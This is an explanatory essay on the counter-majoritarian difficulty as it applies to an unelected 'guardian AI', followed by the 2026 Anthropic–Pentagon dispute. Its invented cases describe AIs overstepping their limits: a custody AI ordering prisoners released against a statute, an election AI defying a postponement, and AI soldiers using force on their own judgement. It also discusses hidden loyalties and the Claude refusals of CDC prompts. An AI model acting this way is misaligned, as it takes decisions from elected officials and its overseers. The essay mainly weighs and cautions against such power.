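# The Counter-Majoritarian Difficulty When an Unelected AI Enforces Rights Against Majorities

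## What is the counter-majoritarian difficulty, and how could it arise with AI?

In many democracies, unelected judges can strike down laws made by elected representatives. The counter-majoritarian difficulty is the problem in constitutional theory of explaining what, if anything, entitles them to do so. The American legal scholar Alexander Bickel named it in 1962 in *The Least Dangerous Branch*, a book about the United States Supreme Court. It has occupied constitutional lawyers ever since, and Friedman (1998) notes in *The History of the Countermajoritarian Difficulty* that some of them call their own interest in it an "obsession".

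The same question arises for a guardian AI, meaning an AI system with the power to block, refuse or undo acts of elected bodies in order to protect rights or procedures. It would share the feature of judges that troubled Bickel, since voters would not have chosen it and could not dismiss it at the next election. It would be very different from a court in many other ways, and much of the debate is about whether those differences make its position better or worse.

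### Judicial review, strong and weak

Judicial review is the power of courts to test laws or official acts against a constitution or bill of rights. Bills of rights mostly use general words, such as "due process" or "equal protection", so judges have to decide what those words require of the specific law before them. Countries differ on what may happen once judges find a conflict. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, a critic of judicial review, sorts these arrangements into strong and weak review, and directs his objections in *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review* (2006) at the strong kind.

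Under strong review, judges can refuse to apply a statute even in a case it plainly covers, and because later courts follow the ruling, the statute no longer has any effect. Some European courts can also remove it from the statute book. Waldron opens with a November 2003 decision in which the highest court of Massachusetts held that the state's marriage laws violated rights in the state constitution by limiting marriage to a man and a woman. The state senate then asked the judges whether civil unions for same-sex couples, with a ban on discrimination against them, would be enough, and in 2004 the judges said no. After that, opponents could reverse the result only by amending the state constitution.

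Britain has weak review, which leaves the final decision on legislation to Parliament. Under the Human Rights Act 1998, judges may declare a statute incompatible with the European Convention on Human Rights, but the statute stays in force, and the declaration does not bind even the parties to the case. Its one legal consequence is that a minister may rely on it to start a fast-track procedure for changing the law.

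Other countries differ from these two to varying degrees. When Waldron wrote, New Zealand's judges could strain to read a statute in a way that avoided a violation, but any declaration that a statute violated rights had no legal effect on the legislative process. Canada's judges may refuse to apply a statute, but a Canadian legislature can protect many laws in advance by stating that they operate "notwithstanding" rights in the national Charter. Waldron still counted Canada's judicial review as strong because legislatures rarely used the clause. He also thought the clause was awkward because a legislature that invokes it appears to admit that it cares little for Charter rights, when usually legislators and judges both care about those rights but disagree about what they mean.

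### Bickel's problem

Bickel wrote that when the Supreme Court declares a legislative act unconstitutional, it thwarts the will of "representatives of the actual people of the here and now". He accepted that parties, committees and lobbies mean legislatures represent the majority only roughly, but thought none of these complexities could alter "the essential reality that judicial review is a deviant institution in the American democracy". By "deviant" he meant that it departs from the system's general rule that people who make binding decisions must face the voters.

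His claim is about who decides, so opinion polls do not settle it. *The Birth of an Academic Obsession* (Friedman 2002) gives polling figures for two well-known examples. When the Supreme Court held racial segregation in public schools unconstitutional in *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), a Gallup poll within a week found that 54% of Americans approved and 41% disapproved, though 71% of Southerners disapproved. The Southern members of Congress who signed a protest against the ruling conceded that they were a minority in Congress. In 1962 and 1963 the Court ruled against official prayer and Bible reading in public schools, and 70% disapproved in a 1963 poll. *Brown* therefore had majority support nationally even though it went against elected state governments, which in the South had been chosen while most Black citizens could not vote. The prayer rulings lacked that national support.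 In both cases, unelected judges had the final say over elected officials.

Bickel nevertheless defended judicial review. He argued that legislators act under pressure and often settle for what is expedient, whereas courts can decide on principle, and can do so after "the hopes and prophecies expressed in legislation have been tested" in practice. Because judges ultimately depend on popular acceptance, he advised them to avoid deciding some questions until society had had time to grapple with them. His defence relies on courts' slowness, their insulation from political pressure and their habit of giving principled reasons, so it would not automatically apply to another unelected body with the same power.

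Not everyone accepts Bickel's framing of the problem. A contributor to SCOTUSblog, a website about the Supreme Court, calls his book "profoundly conflicted" and reports that he had disowned its core argument by the end of his career. The constitutional scholar Erwin Chemerinsky, in *Online Alexander Bickel symposium*, blames Bickel for sending the field on a "misguided and impossible" quest to reconcile judicial review with democracy. This complaint has some merit, because if democracy already includes limits on what majorities may do, a court that enforces those limits hardly departs from it. But part of Bickel's difficulty remains however democracy is defined, since people disagree about what the limits are and someone has to have the last word.

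### What an unelected body can overrule

An unelected body may overrule the executive, an ordinary law, or a constitutional decision made by the people or their representatives. Bickel's sentence groups the executive with the legislature, since the longer quotation in The American Prospect (2005) includes "the action of an elected executive". Waldron rightly separates the two.

In 2025 President Trump imposed tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 statute that gives presidents special powers in national emergencies. On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court held that the statute does not authorize the president to impose tariffs (Congressional Research Service, 2026, *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act*). The vote was six to three (Hickey, 2026, *Supreme Court Rules Against Trump's Emergency Power Tariffs*).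 The Court blocked an elected president's policy, but it did so by interpreting a law that Congress had passed and could change. Waldron says almost everyone accepts that an elected executive must act within the law and that courts may hold officials to it.

This distinction is not always clear. Several colleagues urged Waldron to consider rulings against the executive that depend on very old statutes or on heavy interpretation by judges, where the will of any living legislature is hard to find. He admitted that he needed to say more about such cases, and that extending his argument to them might look like either a welcome application or a reduction to absurdity.

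The difficulty arises when courts strike down ordinary legislation. Since 1914, Congress had let presidents remove members of the Federal Trade Commission only for specified causes (Michigan Public, 2026, *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent*). On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that this restriction violates the Constitution, so Congress cannot restore it by passing it again. The justices also explicitly overruled a 1935 precedent (Congressional Research Service, 2026, *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*). It may be unclear which majority lost in such a case, because the Court set aside a rule made by a Congress of more than a century ago in favor of a sitting elected president.

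A defender of the Court can say that the justices merely held Congress to the law, as they would an official. Waldron points out that this assumes what is in dispute. An official who exceeds a statute has broken a rule the legislature made. But when a legislature is accused of violating a bill of rights, its members and the judges have usually read the same general words differently, and the duty to obey the law doesn't settle whose reading to follow.

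The difficulty is greatest for constitutional amendments and referendums, because amending the constitution is the ordinary way for citizens to override a court's reading of it. After the school prayer rulings, a 1964 poll found 77% in favour of an amendment to permit prayer in public schools. No such amendment was adopted, but citizens were free to pursue one. Judges sometimes restrict this option. In *Romer v. Evans* (1996), the US Supreme Court struck down an amendment to Colorado's constitution that the state's voters had approved in a referendum, leaving its supporters only the far harder path of amending the national constitution. India's Supreme Court has claimed since 1973 that it may annul even amendments to the national constitution if they damage its "basic structure". Also, when voters decide an issue by referendum, nobody can argue that a legislature misrepresented them.

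### Two invented cases

The following two cases are invented. Both are set in a country with an elected legislature of 500 members, working courts, and a bill of rights that protects liberty in general terms.

In the **detention case**, the legislature votes 290 to 210 to let the police hold suspects for 30 days without charge. An AI runs the custody system. It logs each arrest, tracks the time limits and sends instructions to the cells. No court has yet ruled on the new law. The AI concludes that 30 days without charge violates the right to liberty, and orders releases. Citizens disagree in good faith. Supporters of the law think the police need the time to investigate serious plots, and that the people those plots would kill also have rights. Opponents regard a month in a cell without an accusation as punishment without trial. Both sides believe in liberty, and the bill of rights does not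 set a maximum number of days.

In the **election case**, the same majority postpones the next election by two years. The AI that runs the electoral system, from the voter register to the polling stations, refuses to stop the election and keeps preparing for the original date.

The cases differ in what the losing side can do next. Citizens who lost the argument over detention can campaign and try to turn the 290 into a minority at the next election. Those who lost the vote on postponement must wait two more years for that chance, and the majority may postpone again. Postponement also weakens the majority's claim to speak for Bickel's people of the here and now, who elected its members for a fixed term and were not asked to extend it. Waldron holds that a working democracy should settle disagreements like the one over detention in its legislature. Another constitutional theorist, John Hart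 Ely, thought judges were most justified in stepping in when the openness of the political process was itself at stake, as it is in the postponement.

### Why "it was correct" is not an answer

A legitimate decision gives people a reason to abide by it even if they think it is wrong. Suppose a voter who supports the detention law asks why she should put up with the releases, and someone replies that the AI was correct. The reply may be true, and a good argument may persuade her of it. But if she isn't persuaded, the reply only repeats the claim she disputes. The 290 legislators also think they were correct, so if being correct were enough to entitle someone to prevail, each side would claim that right.

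An election gives her a different kind of answer, which is that her vote counted as much as anyone else's and her side may win next time. She can accept this and still be certain that the result was a mistake. Judges also need an answer that people who think they are wrong can accept, and their defenders disagree about what it is. Even the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who supported judicial review, conceded in a passage Waldron quotes that the justices' insight into great moral questions "is not spectacularly special". Correctness still matters in extreme cases, since few people would think that a vote of 290 to 210 to enslave a minority should bind anyone. Thirty days without charge is arguably not that extreme, and decisions in cases like it need something besides their merits.

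How many people accept a decision is a separate question from whether the authority had the right to make it. Friedman cites a survey of community leaders in one small Midwestern town after the school prayer rulings. Of those who thought the rulings wrong, 36% also said they had a duty to accept them. One town is thin evidence about the country, but the survey was right to measure agreement separately from a sense of duty. It measured only what people felt, though, and a public could feel bound by an authority with no right to rule or ignore one that had it.

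### How an AI could raise the problem without being a court

Legal writing on AI and constitutional review has tended to ask the reverse question, how courts or similar bodies should check AI. *Democracy and Distrust in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) takes up Ely's worry about majorities that control the political system at a minority's expense, finds a similar risk in biased AI, and calls for oversight bodies separate from the AI systems they oversee. *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025) argues that the state's AI systems should meet constitutional standards of equality and due process, and that their results should be reviewed for discrimination.

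*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) comes closer to the guardian AI. It describes foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots, as "in fundamental ways, majoritarian machines". Its example is an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic worked with members of the public on a "collective constitution", a set of principles to govern a model's behaviour. Participants voted on each statement, and the constitution left out minority views. The paper proposes a further layer of principles for resolving conflicts between values, so that basic rights do not depend on the vote. This proposal is about how a model should weigh values, and it does not overrule any legislature. But if a model built on such principles controlled the cells, its refusal to let rights yield to majorities would give it power over the people who make the law.

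The custody AI would not need a court to do this, because it acts at the point where the law takes effect. A court that rules against a law relies on other people to carry out the ruling, and after *Brown* the federal government eventually had to send troops to Little Rock, Arkansas. Waldron's test for strong review is whether a body may decline to apply a statute that plainly covers the case. The AI does this each time it releases someone whom the new law allows the police to hold. The statute stays on the books and no judge has ruled on it, but it goes unenforced.

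Someone could give the same system weaker powers. It might report the conflict to a minister and keep the suspect in custody, much like the British arrangement. It might look for the narrowest reading of the statute, as New Zealand's judges do, or follow the statute once the legislature had re-enacted it "notwithstanding" the right to liberty. An AI might also examine bills before they became law. Waldron says a court with that job would be closer to an extra chamber of the legislature than to judicial review, but that the case against giving the role to an unelected body may be much the same as the case against judicial review.

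The AI may appear to treat a suspect the same way whether or not the difficulty arises. Suppose the limit on detention was four days until the legislature voted to raise it. If the police tried to hold someone for a fifth day before the vote and the system released him, it was enforcing a statute, and nobody would have raised Bickel's objection. After the vote, the same release defeats the legislature's decision. An engineer who forgot to enter the new limit would produce that result too, but the ministry could quickly correct the mistake. The difficulty arises when the system keeps to four days because of how it interprets the right to liberty, and the elected government cannot make it do otherwise.

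## What would an AI that protects rights or elections do, and who has proposed one?

A guardian AI might advise a legislature or a court, refuse to do its own part in an act, suspend the act, or enforce its reading of rights against officials, for example by locking a police chief out of his station's cells. Bickel's difficulty grows with the AI's power. People who propose such systems do not always say which of these they mean.

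### Four degrees of power

Suppose first that the custody AI may only advise. It tells legislators before the vote, or judges afterwards, that holding someone for 30 days without charge violates the right to liberty. The 290 legislators can pass the law anyway, and the police can use it immediately. The majority keeps all its formal power, though opponents will probably quote the AI in the next campaign.

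It is hard to tell how much a non-binding objection achieves. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) gives the example of the European Union, where national parliaments may object that a draft law deals with something better left to member states. If the objections represent a third of the parliaments' votes within eight weeks, the European Commission must review the draft but may keep it unchanged. In 2012 twelve parliaments crossed that threshold for the first time, over a draft on the right to collective action, and the Commission withdrew it. The Commission said the draft lacked support among member governments, so the objections may have changed nothing.

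An AI's advice can also have more influence than the word "advice" suggests. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts whether offenders will commit further crimes, provided they were warned about its limits. Judges could take its predictions into account but could not let them determine the sentence. Rost thinks judges can keep to that limit as long as they can still form their own view. If judges followed the custody AI every time because they could not tell when it was wrong, the 290 would in effect face strong review, even though the AI was only meant to advise.

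An AI that is allowed to refuse can decline to do its own part. In the detention case, the effect depends on what happens when the system does nothing. If a cell stays locked until the system sends a release, refusal changes little, because the guards keep the suspect and the ministry hires clerks to do the paperwork. If custody lapses unless the system renews it each day, refusal frees him. Either way, the majority can give the job to people or to another system, but if nobody else knows how to run the cells any more, refusal works as a veto.

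The AI in the election case keeps the polling stations ready after an order to stop, which uses public resources against the legislature's decision. An AI that only refused would decline to send out the notices of postponement, and officials could send them by hand.

With a veto, the AI suspends the detention law itself, and the effect depends on what ends the suspension. If the legislature can lift it by voting again after 60 days, the law is delayed by two months. If lifting it takes two thirds, as overriding a president's veto does in the US Congress, the 290 legislators who voted for the law are 44 short of the 334 votes they need. The suspension might instead last until a court rules, in which case judges would make the final decision and the AI would only have delayed the law.

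An AI that actively enforces rights goes furthest. The custody AI already does some of this by ordering releases, and a stronger version could cancel the passes of officers who re-arrest the people it has freed. The majority could still overrule it by amending the bill of rights, if its operators had built it to follow amendments, or by switching it off, if someone the majority controls holds the switch. If neither condition held, the majority could prevail only by force.

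### Soldiers loyal to democracy

The blogger Scott Alexander argued for armed AI guardians on his site, Astral Codex Ten, in October 2026. He was defending what he calls "handoverism", the view that people may serve their own interests best by putting aligned AIs (ones that reliably pursue human interests) in positions of control. He rejects the separate belief that AIs should replace humans as rulers whatever happens to the humans. His essay offers five proposals, from weakest to strongest, and the first is the closest to a guardian AI.

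His argument for it begins with why democracies survive now. Some high officials may wish to be tyrants, he says, but they need workers to run the economy and soldiers to fill the army. Most workers and soldiers believe in democracy, and would turn on a leader who abandoned it too openly. Powerful AI will probably replace both groups, and a leader who wanted this could speed it up. A small group, possibly including an elected president, could then seize power without anyone else's cooperation. Alexander thinks such a coup could be permanent, because technology that advanced might let the winners control everyone else's minds.

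He then considers ways to prevent it. Spreading AI widely through the economy would not help, because the military still has to take orders from someone. If that person is the president, the president can stage a coup. If the president, the Speaker of the House and the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve each order, they can conspire. He doubts that anyone will build a system requiring 51% of voters to approve every order with private digital keys. His remaining option is to make the AI soldiers loyal to democracy itself, "rather than any human individual or group". He accepts that this would hand power to the machines, since the government would ultimately depend on their having the right values, but he thinks it resembles today's reliance on soldiers, "just more final".

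Alexander's argument is weakest on shared command. He considers three commanders and half the electorate, but no arrangement in between. A country could also require the assent of the opposition leader, a court and a panel of citizens drawn by lot, and each additional party would make a conspiracy harder to organise. That might be too slow in a war, but he does not show that it would fail.

The last step requires someone to judge which orders are democratic, which is a different problem. An order to arrest the whole opposition is easy to judge. The two-year postponement is harder because elected legislators voted for it and would say they speak for the voters. With the detention law, soldiers loyal to the majority would guard the cells, while soldiers whose idea of democracy includes a right to liberty would open them, and both groups could be called loyal to democracy.

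Alexander's argument also supports giving AIs less power than his description of it suggests. AI soldiers can stop a coup that relies on them by refusing to take part. Yet he says that today's workers and soldiers would "rise up to remove" a tyrant, and he calls the proposal "Kemalist AI", after the Turkish army, which once appointed itself guardian of Kemal Atatürk's secular republic and removed elected governments in that role. A defender of this stronger version can reply that refusal fails once the tyrant acquires a second, obedient army. This is a fair point, but the AIs that refused would then need a standing power to use force against elected officials on their own judgement, and Alexander's argument starts from the danger of giving anyone such a power.

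*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways a small group might seize power with AI. Leaders could fill the army or civil service with AIs loyal to them personally. Someone could build a secret loyalty into systems that other people rely on. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems for themselves. Part of the concern is the loss of human refusal, which *Liberty by design up to speed version* also stresses. Employees turn down unethical tasks, whistleblowers alert the public, and most soldiers would not fire on civilians.

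The possibility of secret loyalties is a particular problem for Alexander's proposal, because a loyalty to someone else would be easy to hide in an army that everyone believes is loyal to democracy. Davidson and his co-authors propose much less than an AI that polices the government. They recommend that developers and governments make AI systems refuse to assist coups, and that they audit the systems for hidden loyalties.

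### Stronger proposals, and replies

In Alexander's second proposal, a constitutional amendment lets an AI run for president. He imagines a perfectly aligned "Claude 10" (after Anthropic's model Claude) that is smarter and more honest than the human candidates and closer to the reader's own opinions, and asks whether the reader would vote for it. In the third, citizens each train an AI on their political views and send it to negotiate and vote, keeping the right to override it. Both proposals give AI more to do than the soldiers would, but they answer Bickel better because voters would choose the president and could correct their AI representatives issue by issue. *Spitting in the Face of Glaude* (Zhou, 2026) reports the most extreme idea, a superintelligence so wise and benevolent that people need only tell it, "Please arrange the universe as you see fit."

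Zhou replies that nobody can align an AI perfectly with humanity, because every person and every group is a coalition of competing wills. A settlement that ended the competition for good would leave permanent losers, and he thinks they would be right to reject it. This argument has some force against a guardian with the final say on detention, since one side of a good-faith dispute would lose every time. It has less force against AI soldiers that refuse to join a coup, because their refusal lets the competition continue.

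Others object to giving up self-government even if the results are good. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes a man building AI at a large laboratory who did not prefer rule by a benevolent AI but saw no other option once superintelligence arrives. She complains that even optimistic visions like this leave little room for human self-determination. After Axios said that people at Anthropic were sympathetic to handing control to AI, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied sharing that view. He wrote that people should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security", and that the usual argument against autocracy applies equally to government by AI. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, goes further in one respect by proposing limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative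 to people.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Being Against Handoverism*, doubts that these positions amount to a plan. As far as he can tell, every alternative to handover is worse or too unstable to last, except not building superintelligence at all. His objection is a serious challenge to anyone who expects superintelligence soon and rejects Alexander's conclusion, but a much weaker one to the custody system, which a country can run with ordinary clerks.

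Amodei distinguishes governing from specific tasks an AI might do on its own, such as driving a car or designing a drug. Running the cells looks like one of those tasks, but it starts to look like governing if the legislature changes the limit and the AI keeps applying the old one.

### An AI that follows the law

An AI that refused to break the law could restrain officials without judging what democracy requires. Cullen O'Keefe and his co-authors defend this idea in *Law-Following AI* (2025). They worry about "AI henchmen", agents that obey their users even when ordered to commit crimes, and want designers to build agents that refuse illegal orders, especially agents that governments use. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026), a survey that O'Keefe helped to write, presents law-following as one part of a wider field. The field also borrows lawyers'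 methods of interpretation and uses legal concepts as models for making AI systems trustworthy.

A law-following AI is appealing because of where its rules come from. Kolt and colleagues point out that legislatures and courts make law in public and must answer for it, whereas private companies write most of the standards that govern AI models today. In a plain case, a law-following AI would do what the elected majority had decided. If a minister ordered it to hold a suspect for 40 days, it would refuse, and the 290 legislators who set the limit at 30 would have little reason to object.

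Things are less clear when someone claims that the statute itself is unlawful. Kolt and colleagues note that designers have to choose which areas of law the AI should follow, possibly including constitutional law, and how it should interpret them. An AI designed to follow statutes and leave the bill of rights to the courts will hold the suspect for 30 days, while one designed to follow the bill of rights as well and reason from principles of justice might release him. Kolt and colleagues deliberately take no side between rival theories of law, and they doubt that current systems can do the moral reasoning that the second approach needs. So an engineer's choice could decide whether the AI defers to the legislature, and "follow the law" would accurately describe either choice.

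### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Companies already give general-purpose models written instructions on seizures of power. In the version of Claude's constitution published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic. The reasoning resembles Alexander's. Seizing power has traditionally needed many cooperating people, and Anthropic wants Claude to see itself as one of them and refuse, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether the process is fair, whether the power remains subject to checks such as courts and elections, and whether the people involved are acting openly.

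On these tests the detention law looks legitimate, since a legislature passed it openly and courts and voters can still undo it. Claude might object to the law but would have little reason to treat it as a seizure of power. The postponement looks worse because it removes the voters' check, and Claude might well decline to help with it.

The document goes no further than asking Claude to decline. Its absolute prohibitions, including the one on helping with an extreme and illegitimate seizure of control, limit what Claude may do but do not require it to stop others from doing the same. Anthropic also asks Claude, for now, to rule out reporting wrongdoing to outsiders without authorisation, because it does not yet trust the model's judgement enough.

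OpenAI draws a similar line in its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. In the late 2025 versions, it rules out using the models to erode participation in civic processes and tells them not to appoint themselves enforcers of law or morality. A model following these instructions could refuse to help rig an election, but it could not take over the electoral system to protect an election.

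Both companies want their models to accept human correction. OpenAI's instructions forbid a model from making shutdown avoidance its own goal. Anthropic lets Claude disagree and decline, as a conscientious objector would, but forbids it from resisting legitimate oversight through lying, sabotage or escape. If the people in control lack legitimate authority, for example because they stole the model, Claude should stop helping and become passive, but it should still not resist retraining or shutdown.

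This leaves the elected majority in a strong position. If a model like Claude ran the election system and refused to process the postponement, the 290 could have it switched off and bring in officials or another system. A tyrant could do the same, which is the gap Alexander wants to close. But an AI that resists correction whenever it judges its controllers illegitimate would also resist when that judgement is wrong, and citizens who noticed the error could not fix it. Anthropic's choice seems safer, given how little anyone can yet verify about a model's values.

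Another weakness of the instructions is who writes them. Anthropic can revise Claude's constitution whenever it likes, although Amodei has suggested that representative governments might one day have some input, according to Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*. A company can also refuse before any model has to, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Pentagon.

### A superintelligence with limited authority

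Rost asks what would happen if an AI far more capable than any human institution held real public authority within strict limits. In his hypothetical, a constitution confines the AI to a specified job, such as monitoring treaty compliance. Lower levels of government keep everything else, human institutions can suspend or dissolve the AI's role, and the public must periodically renew it. Rost also assumes that the AI is at least trying to do its job.

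He draws six tests from political theory and AI safety research, tries each on an existing institution whose members know more than the people overseeing them, and then applies all six to the AI. In his view, a proposal must pass every test.

| Test | Question | Existing example | Result for the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can citizens assess the reasons for its decisions? | Sentencing software in *Loomis* | Fails; needs new theory |
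| Accountability | Can overseers see what it does, demand reasons and impose sanctions? | Central banks | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | Can human institutions correct it or shut it down? | Roman dictators and emergency powers | Depends on technical progress |
| Non-domination | Can the governed effectively contest its power? | European Commission | Fails; needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it act only where lower levels of government cannot? | National parliaments' objections to EU drafts | Fails; better design might help |
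| Resilience | Can government carry on if it breaks down? | Financial regulation after 2008 | Fails; better design might help |

The legitimacy failure comes from incomprehensibility, which is a different problem from opacity. COMPAS was opaque because its developer kept its workings secret, and disclosure would have solved that. A superintelligence might disclose everything and still reason in ways that no human could follow, so citizens could not judge whether its reasons were acceptable. The failure on non-domination has the same cause. Legislators who dislike what a central bank does can change its mandate, and they know enough to tell when they should. People would have a formal right to overrule the AI, but Rost doubts that they could use it effectively against a system that outthinks them.

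The other two failures come from the institution's structure. The AI would be a single point of failure, although several AIs checking one another might reduce that risk. Its role would also tend to grow, because legislatures pleased with its work might vote to give it more responsibilities, a crisis might lead it to exceed its mandate, and the borders between policy areas are vague.

Rost claims that the tests would stop working as separate safeguards against a superintelligence. A central bank can be secretive about its reasoning and still have to answer to a committee, and governments can replace its leaders. But understanding a superintelligence's reasons, holding it to account and contesting its decisions would all depend on whether humans can evaluate it, so all three would fail if humans couldn't.

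One objection is that Rost built the result into the question by testing an AI that people cannot understand against standards that require people to understand their rulers. Rost replies that the same tests give varied results for existing institutions, and that a failure may reveal a limit of the theory as well as a fault in the AI. The first reply does not fully answer the objection. Mixed results for central banks and courts show that the tests can distinguish between human institutions, but Rost defines his AI by abilities that make it very likely to fail the legitimacy test. His finding is best read as a conditional one about what happens if an AI has those abilities.

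The custody AI is different because anyone can follow the argument that a month in a cell without charge is incompatible with liberty. The 290 legislators followed it and disagreed, and they could still disagree with an AI that explained itself perfectly. Rost's point about expanding mandates, however, applies even to ordinary systems. If the custody AI did its work well, the same legislature might give it bail decisions, then parole, then sentencing, each by a normal vote, until few officials could do those jobs without it.

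## What happened when an AI company refused terms set by an elected government?

In 2026 Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, went to court over whether the company could limit the military's use of its AI model, Claude. The limits were clauses in a contract, and no guardian AI enforced them. But the government complained, much as critics of judges do, that unelected people were trying to overrule officials who answer to voters.

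### From contract to blacklist

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military customers were looser than its commercial ones and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations. But they always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which no human decides whether to fire. The Department knew this when it gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance.

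In autumn 2025 the Defense Department told Anthropic to drop every restriction on the Department's use of Claude and allow "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into all the Department's contracts for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". He also offered more than once to help the Department move to another supplier.

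On 24 February Hegseth told Amodei and his colleagues that other vendors "would never hold any veto power over" the Department, and gave them until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept its terms. If they did not, he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei replied publicly that the Department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

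About an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and accused the company of trying to make the Department "obey their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution". Hegseth then barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic. He wrote that the company wanted "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military", and that the president and the American people would decide the military's future, "not unelected tech executives". OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, as Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*.

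### Two courts, opposite results

On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a risk under two statutes, one from 2010 and the other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, from 2018. Anthropic challenged them in two different courts on 9 March. Lin blocked the designation under the 2010 statute and the two public bans on 26 March while her case continued. On 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused to do the same for the designation under the 2018 statute. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges thought the "relatively contained" financial harm to one company weighed less than the harm of courts managing military procurement during a war.

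On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She held that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising them, and that they had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also held that the 2010 statute is about sabotage by an adversary and that Anthropic did not fit that description. Her evidence included an email in which Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Department, told Amodei the day after the formal designation, "I think we are very close here." Lin rejected a separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. She also said the Department was free to choose any AI vendor, so her ruling did not require it to accept Anthropic's two limits.

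The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Steptoe, a law firm, explains in *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) that the majority required only that the Secretary's judgement be reasonable and read the 2018 statute as covering risks that involve no malice. The dissenting judge thought that statute required malice too. The majority also rejected the constitutional claims. As a result, Lin's injunction against the wider bans stood, but the Department could keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defense work.

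A spokesperson said the Department has since stopped using Anthropic's products, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, with the request still undecided, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would take the case, citing its reversal of rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

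### Contract terms, a model's refusal and the law

Someone who wants to stop the military from using Claude for mass surveillance could write a ban into its contract, train Claude to refuse, or persuade Congress to forbid it.

Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the contract. It could not read the Department's prompts, and it could not alter or shut down a model once the Department had it. If officers had used Claude for mass surveillance, the company might never have found out.

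A model can refuse a request as soon as someone makes it, even if the contract allows the use and nobody at the company knows. Something like this had already happened in 2025, when the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. Lin gave the incident little weight, but the D.C. Circuit gave it more. The Department had argued that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation, and the majority found that fear reasonable.

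Laws passed by Congress bind the government no matter who supplies its software, and would still have applied under an "all lawful uses" clause. Anthropic's two limits therefore mattered only where the law permitted a use or was unclear. The unclear cases are important because the executive's own lawyers usually decide first what "lawful" means, and some surveillance is so secret that no court reviews their interpretation.

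*Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (Abiri 2026), an essay for the California Law Review, uses the dispute to criticise the constitution Anthropic published for Claude, which asks the model to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately. Anthropic had said that models for the US military "wouldn't necessarily be trained on the same constitution". Abiri argues that the document therefore had no effect where a soldier's right to refuse matters most, and that "the actual constraints were contractual, not constitutional". He credits the company for resisting but wants legislatures, treaties and the public to govern the use of AI to pick bombing targets, so that it does not depend on "the moral fortitude of a single CEO".

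Abiri is right about this dispute, in which the two sides argued over clauses. He overstates slightly when he says the constitution does not govern military models at all, because "wouldn't necessarily" leaves open that Anthropic trains them on something similar. His remedy also requires Congress to act. Until it does, the executive or its suppliers will settle the matter instead.

### Was a majority overruled?

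The government argues that Congress and the courts have already decided what the military may not do, and that voters have left decisions within those limits to a president they can remove. On this view, a supplier that adds its own prohibitions moves some of those decisions to someone voters did not choose and cannot vote out. The problem is worse with AI than with most supplies because the software is built into so many other systems. By Abiri's account, the military went on using Claude in its strikes on Iran after Trump's ban because it was too deeply embedded to take out. Michael made a related point on CNBC in November, saying that the Department's suppliers build weapons and that Anthropic's terms would stop them using Claude to do it (quoted in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026).

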